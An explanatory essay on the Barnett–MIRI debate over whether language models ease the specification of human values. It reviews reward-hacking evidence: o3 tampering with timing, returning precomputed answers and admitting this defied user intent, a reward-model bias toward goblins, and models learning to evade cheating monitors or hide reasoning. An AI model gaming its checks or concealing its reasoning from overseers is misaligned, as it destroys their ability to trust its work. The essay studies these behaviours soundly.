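- Understanding: somewhere inside the AI is an accurate picture of what people value.
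- Specification: people have an explicit function that they can ask how good an outcome is, and its answers are about as reliable as an ordinary person's.
- Caring: the AI acts to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

A machine could understand people perfectly and still lie to them or keep quiet, so understanding alone doesn't give anyone a function they can use to judge outcomes. Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand people and thought it would be hard to make AI care. But he thinks MIRI also described specification as a serious obstacle, because human values are complex, and that GPT-4 has removed much of that obstacle. The owner of Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump could only tell the device to move his mother away from the building. If he could have connected the device to GPT-4, GPT-4 could have given a low score to any outcome in which an explosion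 threw her into the sky.

Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Soares as evidence of what MIRI used to think. In the talk, Soares retold the story from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at a task like this.

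He reads Bensinger's post the same way, as a warning about a machine that follows a flawed utility function exactly. This reading is accurate and supports Barnett's case. If the problem starts with a badly specified function, a better way of specifying the function ought to reduce it.

A year later, Barnett said his language had been careless, because many readers thought he was making the claim he had disowned. He restated his point as one about behavior. Around 2015, he said, many people on LessWrong expected that a general AI would be given a specific goal and would follow it rigidly, even if the goal was flawed. Language models, which he already considers general AIs, usually carry out instructions as the user meant them.

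### MIRI's replies

Yudkowsky answered that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict whether a human would give something a thumbs up. He said Barnett had missed a step in the argument. Wishes are complicated, so what people need to get into an AI's preferences is complicated too, and the methods for getting anything in there are already unreliable. Getting it into the AI's predictions is necessary but solves little of the problem. Yudkowsky compared this to having good ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine.

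Barnett correctly protested that he had explicitly denied attributing the other view to MIRI. One reader who sympathized with MIRI agreed that Yudkowsky seemed to have missed the distinction between a function hidden inside an AI and one that people can consult. But the reader thought Yudkowsky's point still held, because a program that answers ethical questions doesn't give another program any goals.

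Lauro Langosco similarly objected that the central problem was always how to get an AI to care about human values. He quoted Yudkowsky's old remark that a safe genie must share the values that led to the wish. After Barnett clarified the distinction, Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered a function like Barnett's an important part of the problem.

Barnett then quoted a passage from Arbital, which he assumed Yudkowsky had written. According to the passage, a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value" would probably solve the whole problem for a superintelligence. So somebody at MIRI does seem to have considered such a function very important. But that function is much better than GPT-4, because it has to be right about every possible arrangement of matter, including ones no human has imagined, whereas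 Barnett's only has to match an ordinary person's judgment of outcomes described in words.

Soares wrote that the hard part of specifying values is to single out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", and that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a human does isn't enough. He thought it was easy, for example, to see that someone should call an ambulance if a friend is in labor and the car has a flat tire.

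An example with invented numbers shows what he may have had in mind. Suppose a judge rates plans as well as a sensible person would, except that one plan in 10,000 is terrible and the judge rates it superb. Someone who asks the judge about ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of including one of these misjudged plans. A machine that searches a million plans for the highest score will find about 100 of them, at or near the top of its list. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but searching for the highest score selects the plans it misjudges.

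Barnett accepted part of this. He wrote that a human-level specification might have strange bugs if a superintelligence optimized it to the extreme, so people would still need a way to supervise machines more capable than they are. He hoped that millions of human-level AIs with good values would help them find one. His view of superintelligence is fairly close to Soares's, although they disagree about how much GPT-4 had achieved.

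They also disagreed about the broom. Bensinger, who had worked on MIRI's write-ups of the example, said it was a toy problem for mathematicians. Even for a task as simple as filling a bucket, he said, nobody could write a formal description of an agent that would reliably do it and stop, without major side effects. MIRI hoped to annoy somebody into finding one, and was not predicting that real machines would fail at household chores. A critic replied that MIRI had repeatedly said people didn't know how to direct a general AI to do simple, bounded tasks safely. Bensinger's account is plausible, and a language model's sensible advice about buckets doesn't solve the mathematical problem. But someone who heard Soares call the story realistic could reasonably have taken it as a forecast.

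### Yudkowsky's preface

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He pointed out that the essay's central example, the Outcome Pump, isn't an AI, and wrote that he would have used an AI if the essay had been about what AIs can't do. The essay was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which affects how much people have to get an AI to want.

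The essay supports him on the main point. The pump has no mind, so it can't have misunderstood anything. Even if it could have predicted exactly what its owner would think of the explosion, it would have done the same thing unless somebody had connected that prediction to the setting he chose.

The preface makes the essay sound less concerned with AI than it is. The essay opens by sorting genies into kinds and warns that more intelligent ones will find methods nobody would think of. One reviewer of Barnett's post found it implausible that the story wasn't an AI parable, and thought the version Yudkowsky now recommended was narrower and duller than the one he had written. The pump doesn't accept instructions in English. Bensinger correctly said the argument doesn't depend on this detail, but the detail made it easy for later readers to think that a machine that understood English would solve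 the problem.

### What the 2013 post got wrong

In Bensinger's post, the AI does come to understand us, as the title indicates, but the argument relies on this happening only after the AI has its goals and the power to defend them. Bensinger warned that a seed AI might be too simple to grasp an instruction to start understanding instructions.

Others at MIRI seem to have expected the same order. In 2010, someone on LessWrong wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Yudkowsky replied, "Well said", and hoped to remember the line. Barnett guessed that MIRI thought specification would be so difficult partly because it expected machines that understood language to arrive too late to help.

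Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match humans in general science. He called this an update to some of their models of AI. It matters for his 2013 argument because people can now consult a machine that knows a great deal about human values before they decide how to train a more powerful one. The commenter who told him to "solve semantics in a seed" described something close to what happened, although language models are not seed AIs in Bensinger's sense.

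### Whether it is easier to point an AI at our intent

One of MIRI's defenders doubted that Yudkowsky would have been greatly relieved in 2008 to learn that machines would understand language years before superintelligence. Someone would still have to find a way to use that ability to make an AI safe.

A commenter suggested a summary of Barnett's side, which Barnett thought was reasonably accurate. If human values are complex, a programmer has to get a lot of information into an AI's goal and is unlikely to do it by chance. But if a language model already contains that information, the programmer only needs a short piece of code that queries the model about what is good. Someone replied that it also takes very little code to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and that nobody thinks this makes alignment easier.

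The telephone comparison shows that short code isn't enough, but it understates how useful a language model is. Developers can have one model grade millions of another model's answers overnight, which a stranger couldn't do, and then train the second model on the grades. This gives them a practical way, which no one in the 2013 thread had, to use one machine's understanding of people to influence another machine's behavior.

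Another participant said that the complexity argument should consider how complicated a goal is given what the AI already knows, not how long the goal would take to describe from scratch. Suppose a full description of human values takes a million bits. An AI that has already learned all of it might need only 20 more bits to pick it out, about as many as it takes to choose one item from a list of a million. This large saving supports Barnett.

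Unfortunately, the AI will also know about other things that fit the training almost as well. Suppose one of them, "whatever people will rate highly", takes only 17 bits to pick out, three fewer than human values. If the learning method favors simpler goals, with each extra bit halving a goal's chance of being learned, then high ratings are 2³, or eight, times as likely as human values to become the goal. If the lengths were swapped, human values would be eight times as likely. Nobody knows the real lengths, or whether learning works this neatly.

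Training examples in which the two goals require different behavior would help to separate them. But Soares recalled Yudkowsky's argument that an AI unsure which goal it is supposed to pursue could settle the question by producing something that looks good to humans but isn't. The humans would rate it highly, and the AI would conclude that high ratings are its goal.

So the answer to Barnett's question seems to be yes, though less decisively than he suggests. Developers no longer have to describe human values from scratch, but they still have to make sure training selects those values from the many things a model knows about.

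### A goal that nobody wrote down

A LessWrong commenter objected that Barnett's reading, if correct, made the title of the 2013 post misleading and its argument obsolete. The argument assumes that programmers write the utility function by hand, so the commenter thought it didn't apply to language models or to many other designs. They accused the argument's defenders of a motte and bailey, that is, of retreating when challenged to the modest claim that an AI could misinterpret human values in a disastrous way, then returning to the bolder claim that it very probably will.

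The commenter is right that language models don't fit Bensinger's description. Their developers write a learning procedure, choose examples and decide how to grade the answers. The result is a network of billions of numbers, and no single part of it specifies the model's goal. The model may have nothing as tidy as a utility function. A programmer's mistake about happiness therefore doesn't pass directly into a language model, as it would into Bensinger's seed AI.

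Soares accepted that one possible argument for MIRI's conclusion doesn't apply to language models. In that argument, an AI finds humanity completely foreign because it grew from a mathematically simple seed with little exposure to people. Soares said he didn't particularly remember anyone making that argument.

But part of the reasoning still applies to language models. In its technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, MIRI already expected AIs to learn values from data, much as they learn to recognize cats. It warned that a system smart enough to work out the intended goals won't necessarily pursue them unless somebody builds it to do so. Grading during training largely determines which goals a network pursues. If the graders reward something slightly different from what the developers intend, the network can learn to pursue that instead, however well it understands their intentions.

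MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives an example based on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI used a reward model, a program that scores another model's answers during training. It happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar mischievous creatures. The models trained this way learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of those answers to train new models, and this feedback loop left several models fixated on creatures. No programmer wrote code about goblins, and presumably no model needed to misunderstand what users wanted. A small bias in how a model weighs evidence would be harder to notice than a fixation on goblins.

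The distinction between knowing and caring is less clear in a trained network. One participant in the 2023 discussion thought that for GPT-4, predicting what people want and fulfilling it were basically the same thing. Another asked why anyone believed that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences without having them, and what knowledge of its inner workings could justify that belief. These are fair challenges to anyone who says that a language model "doesn't really care", and equally to anyone who says that it does, since either claim is empty if nothing could count against it.

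The most useful answer seems to come from a different commenter, who wrote that current language models do care about our preferences, but that the aim was always to make powerful AIs care *robustly*. Such an AI wouldn't also care about other things that get in the way, and its values would carry over correctly to new situations and hold up when it pursued its goals with much greater force. The commenter said they would be more optimistic if developers could make models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters. People can at least partly test whether developers have done this.

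Barnett has continued to ask for testable claims. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is no standard argument for them to answer and no single text that unifies the AI safety community. One reader objected that insisting on empirical evidence alone is a mistake. The objection is right about Bensinger's logical claim, which needs only a coherent example, but his prediction that the genie won't care does need evidence.

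### Models that cheat and admit it

Some of the best evidence comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that recent models sometimes got high scores on software development and AI research tasks by exploiting the scoring program or the setup of the task. Most of its examples come from o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason through a problem in writing before it answers. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but it returned the answer the scorer had already calculated and tampered with the timing so that its solution seemed to take almost no time.

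Earlier programs had done similar things. METR mentions an AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners, but that AI had no general knowledge of what the game was about or how people meant it to be played. This fits Loosemore's view that a machine does such things because it doesn't understand. But when METR asked o3, after it had produced its plan for the fast program, whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times.

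On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably said that its exploits matched the user's intent. This makes the ten answers more informative, because o3 wasn't just saying no out of habit, but some of its cheating may have come from misunderstanding what the user wanted.

METR then tried changing the instructions on one task, running the model 20 times with each version and counting how often its first response described a plan to cheat. MIRI's report reproduces two of the figures as percentages:

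| What METR told o3 | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| The original instructions | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| To use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| That the task would help scientists do research with real-world consequences | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Asking for the intended methods probably didn't make o3 cheat more. Even if the request had no effect, a gap of at least three runs in either direction would occur about a third of the time. But the experiment is large enough to show that the request didn't work well. If it had cut the true rate to 50%, the chance of seeing 19 or more plans to cheat would have been about one in 50,000. METR also told the model not to cheat and not to reward hack, and it still cheated in most runs.

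All of these runs were on a single task, and the rate of cheating varies widely between sets of tasks. On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, METR detected cheating in only 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30% of runs. One possible reason is that the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench.

The true rates may be higher. On some runs of an earlier model, METR compared its two detection methods, a search for suspiciously high scores and a second AI model that read the transcripts. The methods agreed on two cases of cheating. The AI monitor alone found two more, and the search alone found one. METR relied on the monitor for HCAST. Even if it missed half of the cheating there, o3 would have cheated in fewer than 2% of runs.

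### What this shows about motives

METR's result is a real example of the possibility that Loosemore's 2012 argument left out. A machine did something its users didn't want, and could say so when asked. Knowing their intentions better wouldn't have helped, at least on the task where it answered "no" every time.

This doesn't show that o3 had a goal of its own, as Bensinger's genie does. METR suggests that the model may have seen the tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. The version about helping scientists was meant to make this less likely, but METR admits that the model could probably tell the situation was contrived. The question about intentions also came after the plan, so the answer shows what o3 could work out when prompted, not necessarily what it considered while planning.

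o3 may instead have picked up a habit. METR points out that the model received no reward for its scores in these tests. It had probably learned to cheat during training, where cheating did earn rewards, and kept doing it in similar settings. In one group of tasks, models often wrote code to read an answer key that didn't exist, which looks more like a habit than a clever plan to maximize anything. The behavior also resembles that of the people in MIRI's own comparison, who keep the desires evolution gave them without caring about evolution's "purpose".

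The difference matters because a habit and a goal would develop differently as models become more capable. A model might lose a habit after some retraining and have no reason to resist. A model with a stable goal of getting high scores might protect that goal, as the paperclip machine does. METR's experiments weren't designed to distinguish a habit from a goal, and they don't test a self-improving superintelligence. o3's cheating was also mostly easy to spot, and the model often described what it was doing. METR considered the behavior it had seen relatively benign.

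People behave very differently from the models on the same tasks. METR paid its human test-takers more for better scores, but knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. METR notes that the humans had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. Even so, wanting to score well evidently doesn't have to override what the person setting the task wants.

Models also differ in how often they cheat. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a small comparison on LessWrong, put five models through four scenarios, including a chess game and two in which the model might be shut down. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often even when told not to, followed by o1-preview. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated more than both the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the results, including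 its own, so small differences are weak evidence. Still, the ranking doesn't support the idea that cheating simply rises or falls as models get smarter.

Training seems to matter more. In another set of tests, researchers found that reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching good answers, substantially increased the rate of this kind of exploitation. Changes made at the time of use reduced it but did not eliminate it. Others have found that training a model on low-stakes cheating can lead to new forms of cheating and sometimes to unrelated harmful behavior. Because the researchers changed the training themselves, these experiments are better evidence about causes than METR's observations of finished models. They suggest that a flawed reward can also change how a model behaves on tasks where the flaw is absent.

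The danger also depends on what an AI with the wrong goals would do. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects such AIs to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade with people rather than overthrow anyone by force, since both sides can gain from trade. But like a selfish person who trades with a neighbor, they would have a reason to trade only while robbery was unlikely to succeed.

### Training the cheating away

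The same evidence can be read more optimistically. METR detected no cheating in more than 99% of the HCAST runs, and Barnett is right that people who use language models usually get what they meant. Developers achieved this without having to write out a theory of human values. METR says training models to follow instructions in a wider range of settings might be enough to stop them from exploiting automatically scored tasks. Developers have a commercial reason to try, because customers don't want a program that only appears to work.

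Developers could use one model's understanding to help train another. The first model can read the second's work and classify it as honest or not, and the developers can penalize whatever it flags. In 2013, Bensinger thought it was hard to reward a machine for giving increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas, but a question like "Did this program cheat?" is often much easier to answer.

METR nevertheless warns against this method, because it penalizes only the cheating that the monitor catches. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 90 of those cases. After some training, the monitor reports only three. If it still catches 90% of the cheating, the model now cheats on about three tasks. If the model has learned to cheat in ways the monitor usually misses, and the monitor now catches 10%, the model cheats on about 30. The developers see the same report either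 way. METR cites OpenAI research in which training a model not to exploit a task sometimes made it cheat more cleverly.

It prefers to use the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program and then fix them, without punishing the model. The model then has less to gain from cheating and isn't taught to hide it. This takes more work and fixes only the weaknesses that somebody finds.

For now, a model's written reasoning makes cheating easier to detect. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR designed a classifier to look for cheating in the private reasoning behind a subset of METR's 2,752 past queries to o3. OpenAI sent back the 15 cases the classifier rated most suspicious and ten chosen at random. In the flagged cases, METR found o3 reasoning about cheating in much the same terms as it used in its visible answers. METR worries that heavy training against such a monitor could teach models to leave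 these thoughts out of their reasoning. It writes that if blatant cheating stopped appearing, people would have to check more carefully that the problem was really gone.
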